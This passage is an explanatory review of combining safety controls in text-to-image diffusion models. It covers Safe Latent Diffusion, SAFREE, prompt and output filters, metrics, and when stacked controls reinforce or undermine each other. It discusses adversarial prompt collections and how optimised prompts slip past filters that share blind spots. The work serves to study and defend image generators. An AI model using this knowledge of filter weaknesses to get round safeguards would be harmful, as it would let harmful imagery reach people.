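# Combining safety controls in a generative model: when they reinforce each other and when they conflict

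## Where safety controls act in an image generator, and how a combination is judged

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Such models learn from huge collections of captioned web images, including violent, sexual and hateful ones. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how often such a model generates this kind of material. They collected 4,703 prompts from real users that seemed likely to produce inappropriate pictures, named the test set I2P, and ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images, although only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic text.

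Developers can retrain the generator until it no longer produces a given concept on request, which gives an *unlearned model*. They can also leave the weights alone and add an *inference-time control*, a safety measure that acts while the model generates. Two or more such controls active in the same generation form a *stack*. The question is whether adding a second control improves safety, changes nothing, or makes the stack less safe than the better control alone. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022 and well behind current generators, so their numbers may not carry over.

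Some controls *block*, so the user gets a refusal or a blank instead of a picture. Others *steer*, so generation continues but produces a different picture. If two blocking controls run in a row and neither alters what the other inspects, a harmful image gets through only when both miss it. The second control adds its own false alarms, but it cannot make the output more harmful. Steering controls offer no such guarantee, because each one changes what the other works on.

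### From prompt to picture

The prompt "a woman bathing in a river, oil painting" contains nothing improper, but a generator could easily produce a nude from it, which may be fine for an adult painter but not for a child.

A *prompt filter* can act before the generator runs. It classifies the text, or a numerical version of it, and refuses prompts that look unsafe. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three such filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using collections of nudity and violence prompts, several of them adversarial. They set each filter to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. An ordinary text classifier caught 25% of the unsafe prompts. Latent Guard, which checks the text encoder's output for harmful concepts, caught 40%, and so did GuardT2I, which uses a language model to translate that output back into plain words.

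A request that passes goes to a text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, this is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. Together, these vectors are the *text embedding*. The image model receives the prompt only through this embedding, so an *embedding edit* changes the request itself, which is a form of steering. The control SAFREE works mainly at this stage.

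The picture begins as random numbers. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, showed that the diffusion process need not run on pixels: they trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid and a decoder that restores it, and did all the denoising on the grid. For a 512-by-512 picture in Stable Diffusion, the grid has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. This compressed, noisy image is the *latent*. The text embedding influences it through cross-attention, a layer type that occurs many times in the denoising network:

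$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent's current features, one for each position. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the token vectors, and $d$ is the length of a query. For each position, the softmax turns the matches with the tokens into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how strongly "bathing" or "river" influences that part of the picture.

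An *attention change* steers generation by altering the attention weights. In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) did this on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, after attaching an adapter that made it produce unsafe images. They first fitted classifiers to find attention patterns that go with harmful content. At every generation step, their method makes five small optimisation updates to move the attention weights away from those patterns.

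Each round in which the network predicts the noise in the latent and removes part of it is a *denoising step*. The network makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, made this possible with a single network by dropping the condition at random during training and putting a null token in its place. At generation the two predictions combine into one:

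$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, and $c_p$ is the embedding of the prompt. The network predicts the noise $\epsilon(z_t, c_p)$ with the prompt and $\epsilon(z_t)$ without it, and the sampler uses the combined prediction $\tilde{\epsilon}$. The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction, and the guidance scale $s_g$ sets how far to move in that direction. At $s_g = 1$ the formula gives the plain prompted prediction. Values above 1 go past it, which makes the image match the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Li and colleagues set $s_g$ to 7.5 for both older Stable Diffusion models. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w = s_g - 1$, so the same setting can appear as different numbers in different papers.

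The noise prediction is the most common place to steer, and correcting it to push the image toward or away from something is called *guidance*. The simplest form of guidance is a *negative prompt*, a text that names what the image should not contain. The prediction given that text replaces $\epsilon(z_t)$ in the formula, so the bracket points away from that prediction. A control's *safety direction* is the vector along which it moves the embedding or the latent, whatever its method.

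The cycle runs about 50 times. Li and colleagues used 50 steps on all five of their generators, while Azam and colleagues used 28. Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev predict the latent's velocity (the direction in which it should move) rather than its noise, but they can also combine a prompted prediction with an unprompted one.

A control can also stop a generation partway through. Li and colleagues' method compares the network's internal activations with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15, feeds simple statistics of the differences to a linear classifier, and stops a flagged generation after step 15. It caught 95% on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test in which the prompt filters caught 25 to 40%. The developers reported these figures for their own method, but the gap is wide and suggests that the early denoising steps hold safety information that is hard to get from the words of the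 prompt.

After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels, and an *output filter* can inspect the result. Stable Diffusion ships with a filter that compares the image with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn", and blocks it if it matches (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*). This filter is easy to remove from an open model. Schramowski and colleagues found that the image site Lexica was generating pictures that the filter blocks.

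### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues proposed *Safe Latent Diffusion*, or SLD, in the same paper, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023. Researchers who test stacks use it again and again, so its details matter. SLD adds to classifier-free guidance a third noise prediction, $\epsilon(z_t, c_S)$, where $c_S$ is the embedding of a fixed list of about twenty harms, from hate and violence to nudity and weapons. The combined prediction becomes

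$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

The second bracket is the direction in which the list of harms would pull the image, and SLD subtracts it. The factor $\mu$ decides where and how strongly. It takes a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \phi = s_S\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_S)\big]$$

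(The paper prints "max" where this has "min", but its text describes a ceiling at 1, which only "min" gives.) The case distinction limits SLD's correction to places where the prompt's prediction is close to the unsafe one, because there the prompt is steering the image toward the listed harms. Elsewhere the prompt is steering the image in a different direction, so SLD applies no correction.

In an invented example for one number in the latent, the prediction without a prompt is 0.20, the unsafe prediction is 0.30 and the prompt's prediction is 0.305, with a threshold $\lambda$ of 0.01 and a safety scale $s_S$ of 1,000. The difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one is 0.005, which is under the threshold. $\phi$ is 5, and the ceiling reduces $\mu$ to 1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the ordinary formula gives 0.99 and SLD gives 0.24, so SLD removes almost all of the prompt's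 effect. Had the prompt's prediction been 0.35, the difference would have exceeded the threshold and SLD would have changed nothing.

However, "close" describes this test only loosely. The test uses the signed difference between the two predictions, so a prompt prediction far below the unsafe one also passes.

Two further parts spread the correction over time. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps SLD withholds $\gamma$, so that the composition of the picture can form first; what the best moment is to switch guidance on is a matter for experiments on timing. A momentum term also accumulates past corrections, in the warm-up too, and adds a share of them to the current one:

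$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big] + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

with $\nu_0 = 0$. The scale $s_m$ sets how much the accumulated correction $\nu_t$ counts, and $\beta_m$ how slowly it changes. Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings, and papers on stacks usually name the one they used. The last column gives the share of I2P images that the classifiers flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 39% with no control.

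| Setting | $\delta$ | $s_S$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% |

A plain negative prompt with the same list of harms reached 18%. The SLD paper concludes that negative prompting mitigates less than SLD, which holds for Strong and Max but not for Medium. Max also differs from the other three settings because its threshold of 1.0 lets almost every number in the latent pass the test. *SP-Guard* (2025), a later proposal for more selective guidance, shows Max's correction covering the entire image. A stack that contains SLD-Max therefore has little of the selectivity the formula was meant to provide.

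### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, intervene earlier, on the text embedding. The user supplies a few phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and everything that one can build by adding and scaling these columns is the unsafe subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

projects any vector onto that subspace. $(I - P_C)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps only what lies outside it.

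SAFREE then looks for the tokens that carry the unsafe meaning. It leaves out each token $i$ in turn, averages the vectors of the others into $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and computes the length of the part of this average outside the unsafe subspace, $\|(I-P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i}\|$. If removing a token moves the prompt noticeably further from that subspace, the token was pulling the prompt toward it. SAFREE flags a token when this length exceeds the average for the other tokens by more than 1%.

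A flagged token gets a new vector. Deleting it outright would leave a damaged sentence and a worse picture, so Yoon and colleagues project it instead:

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal{I}}\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

where $p$ is the original embedding and $P_{\mathcal{I}}$ projects onto the space that the averaged vectors $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$ span, to keep the result near the original prompt. Unflagged tokens stay as they were. The authors describe the new vectors as orthogonal to the unsafe subspace. Strictly, the formula does not ensure this, since the last projection can put back a little of what the first one took out.

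The edited embedding serves only for the first part of the generation, up to step

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

rounded to a whole number. The more the projection changed the prompt, the lower the cosine and the longer the edit lasts. The range is narrow, though. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which puts $t'$ between 5 and 8.8, so the edit lasts for about the first five to nine steps whatever the prompt. SLD-Medium waits ten steps before it starts. If one combined the two at these settings, they would hardly ever act on the same step, and SLD would work on a latent that SAFREE had already shaped.

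SAFREE's second component acts on the latent features during the same early steps. It uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse structure from fine detail in the features produced with the original embedding and in those produced with the edited one. Where a coarse component is larger with the edited embedding, it scales that component down. SAFREE therefore corrects in two places, although papers on stacked controls count it as one control.

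SAFREE blocks many more of the prompts that researchers designed to defeat safeguards than SLD does. Yoon and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the attack collection Ring-A-Bell, 83% of prompts succeeded with no control, 57% with SLD-Max and 11% with SAFREE. On MMA-Diffusion, another collection, the figures were 96%, 84% and 59%. Since SAFREE still let through more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, a second control could block many more. Both controls slow generation. They take about 9.8 seconds an image at 100 steps, compared with 6.8 for a generator with edited weights and no inference-time control.

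### The instruments

All of these comparisons are based on the *harmful rate*, the share of generated images that a classifier flags as harmful. Papers call it the *attack success rate* when the prompts were written to defeat safeguards. Some report the *defense success rate* instead, which is one minus the harmful rate.

Two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, do most of the flagging. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Q16, from *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022), is built on CLIP and classifies images as acceptable or inappropriate based on people's moral ratings of photographs.

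Neither classifier is very exact. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet, which was trained only on real-world images, is less accurate on AI-generated ones. Q16 is overcautious. Schramowski and colleagues put its false-positive rate at about the 9% harmful rate they measured for SLD-Max, so most of the images still flagged under SLD-Max may be harmless. Below that level, a further drop in the harmful rate is little evidence of greater safety. Definitions of harm also vary. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals as nudity, while Azam and colleagues also counted breasts and buttocks, so a rate from one paper cannot serve as the baseline for a rate from another.

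A control can bring the harmful rate to zero by ruining every picture, so papers also report image quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of a reference set, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how similar CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt are. It is the usual proxy for *prompt fidelity*, which is how well the image still shows what the prompt legitimately asked for.

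FID depends on the reference set. SLD-Max has an FID of 18.8 in its own paper, where Stable Diffusion without safety controls has 14.4. In the SAFREE paper, SLD-Max has an FID of 50.5 because Yoon and colleagues measured the distance from Stable Diffusion's outputs.

### Four rates for one stack

To judge a stack of controls A and B one needs four harmful rates: with neither control, with A alone, with B alone and with both. They have to come from the same prompts, the same generator and the same classifier, and preferably from the same random starting noise. Papers use words such as "complementary" and "conflict" loosely, sometimes for any stack that beats one of its parts, so the terms have fixed meanings here. A stack is *complementary* if its harmful rate is lower than that of each control alone. It is *redundant* if it does about as well as its better control alone. *Destructive interference*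 is the case in which the stack has a higher harmful rate than its better control alone. In invented numbers:

| Outcome | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 60% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Redundant | 60% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Destructive interference | 60% | 30% | 40% | 37% |

The stack in the last row is still far safer than no control, and safer than B alone. Someone who already runs B, adds A and sees the rate fall from 40% to 37% will think adding A worked, but they would have to measure A alone to learn that dropping B would have been better. Many published comparisons leave out one of the four rates, often the one for A alone. The rate with neither control is needed to compute the independence benchmark, which is the rate to expect if each control cut harm by the same fraction with or without the other.

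Schramowski and colleagues provide a real example of the four rates. They tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on version 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data for sexual content. Filtering happens before training, so the two measures are not strictly a stack, but the arithmetic is the same. On the sexual prompts of I2P, the harmful rate was 35% with neither measure, 29% with filtering, 6% with SLD and 5% with both. Over all of I2P, the rates were 39%, 40%, 9% and 10%. Schramowski and colleagues write that the combination gives the highest mitigation, but this holds only for the sexual prompts, where it was one point better than SLD alone. On the full set it was one point worse. Because Q16's false alarms contribute to rates this low, "redundant" is the safer verdict for both sets of prompts. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so even this comparison does not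 isolate the effect of filtering.

The more images a test uses, the smaller the difference it can detect between a stack of controls and a single control. With 300 images, a 30% rate of unsafe images has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a rate of 28% for the stack isn't enough evidence that it works better than a single control at 30%. Many attack collections contain only a few hundred prompts. Repeating each prompt with new starting noise reduces the error for those prompts, but doesn't show how well the stack would work on others.

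## Theory: when two corrections should add up, overlap or cancel

The four harmful rates show whether a stack does better than either control alone. To judge whether it does as well as it should, we also need to predict the rate it would have if neither control disturbed the other. We can make this prediction with probability theory for filters that block. Controls that steer are harder to predict because their corrections can point in different directions.

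### Two filters in a row

Take a set of prompts for which an uncontrolled generator produces harmful images at a rate $h_0$. Filter A alone lowers the rate to $h_A$ and filter B alone lowers it to $h_B$. A filter can only remove images, so A misses a fraction $h_A/h_0$ of the harmful ones and B misses a fraction $h_B/h_0$. If a miss by A makes a miss by B neither more nor less likely, the fraction that both miss is the product, and the stack's harmful rate is

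$$h_{AB} = h_0\cdot\frac{h_A}{h_0}\cdot\frac{h_B}{h_0} = \frac{h_A\,h_B}{h_0}$$

This is the *independence benchmark*. If 60% of images are harmful with neither control, 30% with A alone and 40% with B alone, the benchmark is 20%. A stack at 15% does better than independence predicts. A stack at 25% is still complementary, since A alone only reaches 30%, but B contributes less than independence predicts: it removes a third of the harmful images on its own, but only a sixth of those that remain after A.

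Pharmacologists use the same rule for drug combinations and call it Bliss independence. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, write it as $E_{AB} = E_A + E_B - E_A E_B$, where each $E$ is the probability that a drug has its effect. If $E$ is instead the fraction of harm that a control removes, this is the formula above. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy* applies it to antiviral drugs that attack different stages of a virus's replication, so that the second drug can stop what got past the first. Foucquier and Guedj also describe a weaker test, Highest Single Agent, which compares the combination only with the more effective of its drugs. A stack that counts as complementary has passed this test, but Foucquier and Guedj warn that passing it is very limited evidence of synergy.

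The benchmark is of little use when one of the controls is weak. For SLD on the model with filtered training data, the benchmark for sexual prompts is 29 × 6 / 35, or 5.0%, which matches the measured 5%. But SLD alone gave 6%, and a test of ordinary size can't distinguish 5% from 6%.

When the controls steer, a combination that beats the independence benchmark may also show only that more steering works better. Foucquier and Guedj give the example of a drug that has 25% of its maximum effect at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. If someone split the larger dose into two equal doses and treated them as different drugs, Bliss independence would predict an effect of about 44%, and the observed 91% would look like strong synergy. The same can happen with the strength of a safety control. SLD's Weak setting reduces the harmful rate on I2P from 39% to 29%, so the benchmark for two independent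 controls of that strength is about 22%. Switching SLD alone from Weak to Medium gives 19%, although the comparison is loose because Medium is much more than twice as strong as Weak. A fair test would include each control alone at a higher setting.

### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption because filters tend to miss the same prompts. Suppose that half of the harmful prompts in a test are plainly worded and half are adversarial, and that two filters each miss 10% of the plain prompts and 90% of the adversarial ones. Each filter misses half of the prompts overall, so if their errors were independent, 25% would get past both. But if their errors are independent only within each group, both filters miss 1% of the plain prompts and 81% of the adversarial ones, or 41% overall. If the uncontrolled harmful rate is 60%, the two filters together reduce it to about 25%, rather than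 the 15% expected under full independence.

If the second filter has the opposite strengths, missing 90% of the plain prompts and 10% of the adversarial ones, each filter still misses half of the prompts overall. Together they miss only 9%, and the stack's harmful rate is about 5%. The single-filter rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

Bliss's own version of the rule allowed for this with a correlation $r$ between the susceptibilities to the two drugs, as the review *Drug Combinations* explains. Rewritten for harmful rates, with A as the stronger control, it is

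$$h_{AB} = h_A\left[1-(1-r)\left(1-\frac{h_B}{h_0}\right)\right]$$

At $r=0$ this is the independence benchmark, and at $r=1$ only the stronger control has an effect. With rates of 60%, 30% and 40%, the stack's rate is 20% at $r=0$, 25% at $r=0.5$ and 30% at $r=1$. The two filters that shared a weakness to adversarial prompts have an $r$ of 0.64. One can estimate $r$ only by running the stack.

The four rates must satisfy two limits even if we assume nothing about correlation. In the same example, A blocks 30 points of harm and B blocks 20. The remaining harm is lowest, at 10%, if the filters block entirely different images, and highest, at 30%, if B blocks only images that A also blocks. The upper limit rules out destructive interference, as long as neither filter changes what the other inspects.

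In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work out how much correlation between failures matters for AI safety in general. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures coincided perfectly, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would be useless. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques on seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability. Three techniques that are easy to adopt share almost all of these weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. All three rely on pretraining followed by fine-tuning and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Dung and Mai stress that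 their comparison rests on judgement rather than measurement. It also mostly concerns methods applied in training, so it doesn't show how correlated the failures of two image filters are.

Their practical advice does apply here. They argue that a technique that fails often, but for different reasons, can be worth more than a reliable one that fails where the others do. Suppose filter A misses 30% of harmful images. Adding a second filter that misses 25%, all of which A also misses, lets 25% through. Adding instead a much worse filter that misses 60%, independently of A, lets only 18% through.

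In an image generator, two filters that read the same signal probably miss many of the same cases. Latent Guard and GuardT2I both work from the text encoder's output, and each caught 40% of the unsafe prompts in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Together they would catch 64% if their misses were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much their catches overlap. A prompt that an attacker has optimised to make the encoder's output look harmless may well get past both. A check on the finished picture doesn't use that output, so it seems a better addition to either filter.

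### What the second filter costs

Every filter also refuses some harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly flag 5% of them, together they refuse 9.75% if their errors are independent and 10% if the errors never overlap. Correlation helps here, because two filters that raise the same false alarms still refuse only 5%.

Adding a second filter can block many more harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that each filter catches 40% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. One filter blocks 40 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. Adding a second, independent filter raises these numbers to 64 and about 965, so it blocks 24 more harmful requests and about 470 more harmless ones. The first filter could instead be made stricter until it also blocked 965 harmless requests. If it then caught more than 64 harmful ones, the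 second filter would not be worth adding.

The measured effect of a filter also depends on which images are counted. If 30 of 100 generated images are harmful and a filter blocks 20 harmless ones and no harmful ones, users still receive 30 harmful images, but the harmful share of what they receive rises from 30% to 37.5%. To avoid this artefact, the harmful share has to be calculated over all requests, with blocked requests counted as safe.

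### Adding and averaging corrections

A steering control doesn't catch or miss an image. At each denoising step it adds a correction to the noise prediction, and this correction is a vector with a length and a direction. If two controls supply corrections $u$ and $v$ of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, their sum has length

$$\|u+v\| = \sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$$

Adding them makes the total correction larger when they agree, so a designer may prefer to average them, which halves the length.

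| Angle between the corrections | Length of the sum | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 |

If two corrections of equal length point 120° apart, their sum is only as long as each one alone, and at 180° they cancel. Their average is shorter than a single correction at every angle except 0°.

How much safer the combined correction makes an image depends on how far it moves the image away from the harm actually in it, so the correction's length is a poor guide to safety. Let $d$ be the unit vector in the direction that reduces this harm fastest. A correction $u$ then removes an amount $u\cdot d$ of the harm, and its component perpendicular to $d$ changes the image without making it safer.

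Suppose A removes 1.0 units of harm and B adds back 0.3, perhaps because B targets violence and its correction happens to push towards nudity on this prompt. The sum removes 0.7 and the average removes 0.35, both less than A alone. If both corrections have length 1 and A points exactly along $d$, the angle between them is about 107° and their sum has length 1.18, so the sum is longer than A's correction even though it removes less harm.

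The opposite can happen at an even wider angle, such as when two corrections lie 60° to either side of $d$ and so 120° apart. Each removes 0.5 on its own. When they are added, their sideways parts cancel and their parts along $d$ add up to 1.0, so together they remove twice as much harm as either control alone and disturb the rest of the picture less. To tell whether two controls conflict, one therefore needs each control's angle to the harm as well as the measured angle between them.

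When corrections are small, adding two of them removes more harm than the better one alone, as long as the other also removes some. The sum does worse than the better one only if the other increases the harm. Averaging them never removes more harm than the better one alone, and it removes less whenever the two remove different amounts. If A removes 1.0 and B removes 0.6, the sum removes 1.6 and the average removes 0.8. A designer who averages two corrections to protect image quality therefore gives up safety even when both push in the same direction.

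The harmful rate doesn't follow these amounts exactly. The classifier either flags an image or doesn't, so if removing 0.7 already keeps an image below its threshold, removing 1.6 doesn't lower the rate further. Two controls can therefore work well together on every image and still look redundant in the harmful rate. The direction $d$ also varies between prompts and between steps, and nobody can read it directly from the network.

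### Comparing controls from different stages

SAFREE edits the text embedding, while SLD corrects the noise prediction. An angle between the two makes no sense as long as they lie in different spaces. But the embedding only affects the picture through the network's predictions, so one can translate the edit. If a control changes the prompt's embedding from $c_p$ to $c_p+\delta$, then for a small $\delta$

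$$\epsilon(z_t, c_p+\delta) \approx \epsilon(z_t, c_p) + J\delta, \qquad J = \frac{\partial\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p)}{\partial c_p}$$

The matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each number in the noise prediction to each number in the embedding. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the prompted prediction by $s_g$, so the edit shifts the combined prediction by $s_g J\delta$. SLD shifts it by $-s_g\gamma$. Both shifts are vectors in the latent's space, so we can add them or compute the angle between them.

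SAFREE's edits may be too large for a first-order approximation. In that case, one can compute the exact shift by running the network on the same latent with the original and the edited embedding and subtracting the results. This requires one additional prediction.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which describes a controller that can run on top of SLD or SAFREE, makes a version of this comparison. With SAFREE, the controller computes how the unsafe and filtered parts of the prompt each change the denoising, and compares such vectors by their cosine. One of its measures is the positive part of the cosine between the direction that suppresses harm and the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt. A high value means that the two are entangled, so a correction strong enough to suppress the harm could damage what the user legitimately wanted.

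Such a comparison is only valid for one latent at one step, so it can't cover SAFREE and SLD-Medium, which rarely act together. The geometry also requires each control to make the same correction whether or not the other is present. SLD's correction can change when another control is added, because $\gamma$ depends on the prompt's own prediction.

### When one control removes what another relies on

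Machine-learning security researchers found dependencies of this kind before anyone combined controls in image generators. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers with pairs of protections. In one protection, watermarking, the owner teaches the classifier arbitrary labels for a secret set of images in order to recognise a stolen copy later. Another, differentially private training, limits how much any single training example can influence the model. Watermarking works only if the model memorises unusual examples, which private training prevents. Combining them reduced the classifier's accuracy on the secret images from 97% to 36% for MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 97% to 12% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

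Szyller and Asokan had theoretical reasons to suspect a conflict in all six pairs they tested, but found one in only three. In one of those three, they expected adversarial training, which makes a classifier robust to tiny manipulations of its input, to harm the watermark. Instead, the watermark survived and robustness dropped from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10. A plausible mechanism for conflict therefore still needs to be tested.

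Their definition of conflict also differs from destructive interference. Each of their protections serves its own purpose, and a pair conflicts if combining them makes either one worse at its purpose by more than a set margin, for example 30 points of watermark accuracy. Their framework assumes that a protection never works better in a pair than alone. But two safety controls in an image generator usually target the same harm, so they can work better together than alone, which is the reason for stacking them.

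Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) traced such conflicts to two causes in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. The earlier defence may rely on a weakness that the later one repairs, as the watermark relies on memorisation, or the later defence may overwrite the earlier one's changes. The researchers based a checklist, Def\Con, on these causes and compared it with the common rule that defences don't conflict if they act at different stages. On 30 new combinations, the checklist had a balanced accuracy of 86% and the common rule 36%. This measure weights conflicts and non-conflicts equally, so random guessing gives 50%.

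This counts against the idea that an embedding edit and a guidance term are safe to combine because they act at different points. But the stages that Duddu and colleagues distinguish are before, during and after training, and every inference-time control belongs to the last. Under their checklist, two defences in the same stage don't conflict if the later one makes only local changes. Changes to single generations seem to count as local, so almost any stack of inference-time controls would pass. The checklist also doesn't cover directions. Its question of whether one control relies on something that another removes still applies to inference-time controls.

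SLD relies on a signal of this sort, the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one. If another control has already cleaned the prompt, this difference changes, and SLD may switch off. This is an inference from the formula, and the formula itself shows that the matter is less simple than it sounds. Take the earlier example of one number in the latent again, with an unprompted prediction of 0.20, an unsafe prediction of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.01:

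| Prompt's prediction | Result without SLD | Result with SLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.305 (original prompt) | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.315 (an edit raises it) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.22 (an edit lowers it) | 0.35 | −0.40 |

In the second row, a tiny edit moves the prediction past the threshold, so SLD no longer acts and the result is further from the unprompted value than it was with no control. In the third row, the edit brings the result most of the way back to the unprompted 0.20. SLD still acts at full strength, because its test uses the signed difference, and pushes the result far past 0.20. A latent in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 such numbers, and a cleaned prompt would probably switch SLD off for some of them and not for others.

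SLD's momentum makes its correction fade out gradually instead of stopping at once. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that momentum can keep the guidance active for a limited time after the difference grows. This time is short at the Medium setting, where the accumulated correction shrinks to 58% of its previous size with each step once SLD detects nothing more to correct. At Strong it shrinks only to 85% with each step, so it lasts longer.

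The recommended settings also make this failure unlikely for SAFREE and SLD. By the time SLD-Medium starts, SAFREE has restored the original embedding, so SLD uses the original prompt, although the latent has been altered and some momentum remains from the warm-up. SLD-Max acts from the beginning, but almost every number passes its test, so SAFREE can rarely change the result. The risk should be greater for SLD-Strong, which can overlap with SAFREE for a few steps at a low threshold, and greatest for a control that edits the prompt for the whole generation.

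If the first control removes the harm, it does not matter that it also removes the signal the second control relies on. SLD, for example, does not need to act on a prompt that is now harmless. The danger arises when the first control removes the signal but leaves the harm. Suppose control A runs before control B, and B alone would handle 80 of 100 harmful prompts. A handles 50 and, in the other 50, hides the signal that B relies on. Together they fail on 50 prompts, whereas B alone would fail on 20. Running a steering control before a blocking control can also void the blocking control's guarantee, because a filter that receives a rewritten prompt may pass a request it would have refused in the original wording. Unlearning a concept might also weaken a later control that guides the model away from that concept, because such guidance uses the model's own prediction for it.

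### Pushing too far

Two controls that push in exactly the same direction can also overcorrect. If a correction of 1.0 is enough to remove the harm and each control supplies 1.0, their sum is twice what is needed. The excess can't make the image safer, but it can move the latent into regions that the network rarely saw in training. This explanation of how stacked controls fail is again an inference, though results from single controls give it some support.

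Schramowski and colleagues capped SLD's factor $\mu$ to avoid visible artefacts, and noted that predictions outside the range of the training data lower image quality. Yoon and colleagues found that removing unsafe content from prompts by hard filtering can shift the distribution of the images and degrade them, even when the generator's weights are unchanged. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) reports that applying a safety direction from too early a step considerably changes the meaning of the image.

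Stacking controls makes overshoot harder to prevent because each control limits only its own correction. SLD caps $\mu$ at 1 however far an embedding edit has already moved the prediction, as in the third row of the table. A designer could instead cap the length of the combined correction. This cap would shorten the correction most when the controls agree, because their sum is longest then, and would bring back some of the loss from averaging.

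Overshoot can make the measured harmful rate too low or too high. NudeNet may fail to flag a ruined picture, which makes the combined controls look complementary, while Q16 may flag a distorted body as disturbing.

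## Experiments that add one inference-time control to another

Researchers who propose a new control often test it on top of SLD or SAFREE, and these tests are the most direct evidence on stacking. Most use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts written to produce nudity, and few report all four harmful rates.

### A control that works from pictures

SLD and SAFREE both describe the unwanted content in words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use pictures instead. Their control, Safe Denoiser, relies on the fact that predicting the noise in a latent amounts to guessing the finished picture. For a latent $x_t$, the ideal guess is the average of all clean images that could have led to it, weighted by how likely each one is. If a fraction $\pi$ of that weight belongs to unsafe images, the average is a mixture:

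$$E_{\text{data}} = (1-\pi)\,E_{\text{safe}} + \pi\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives

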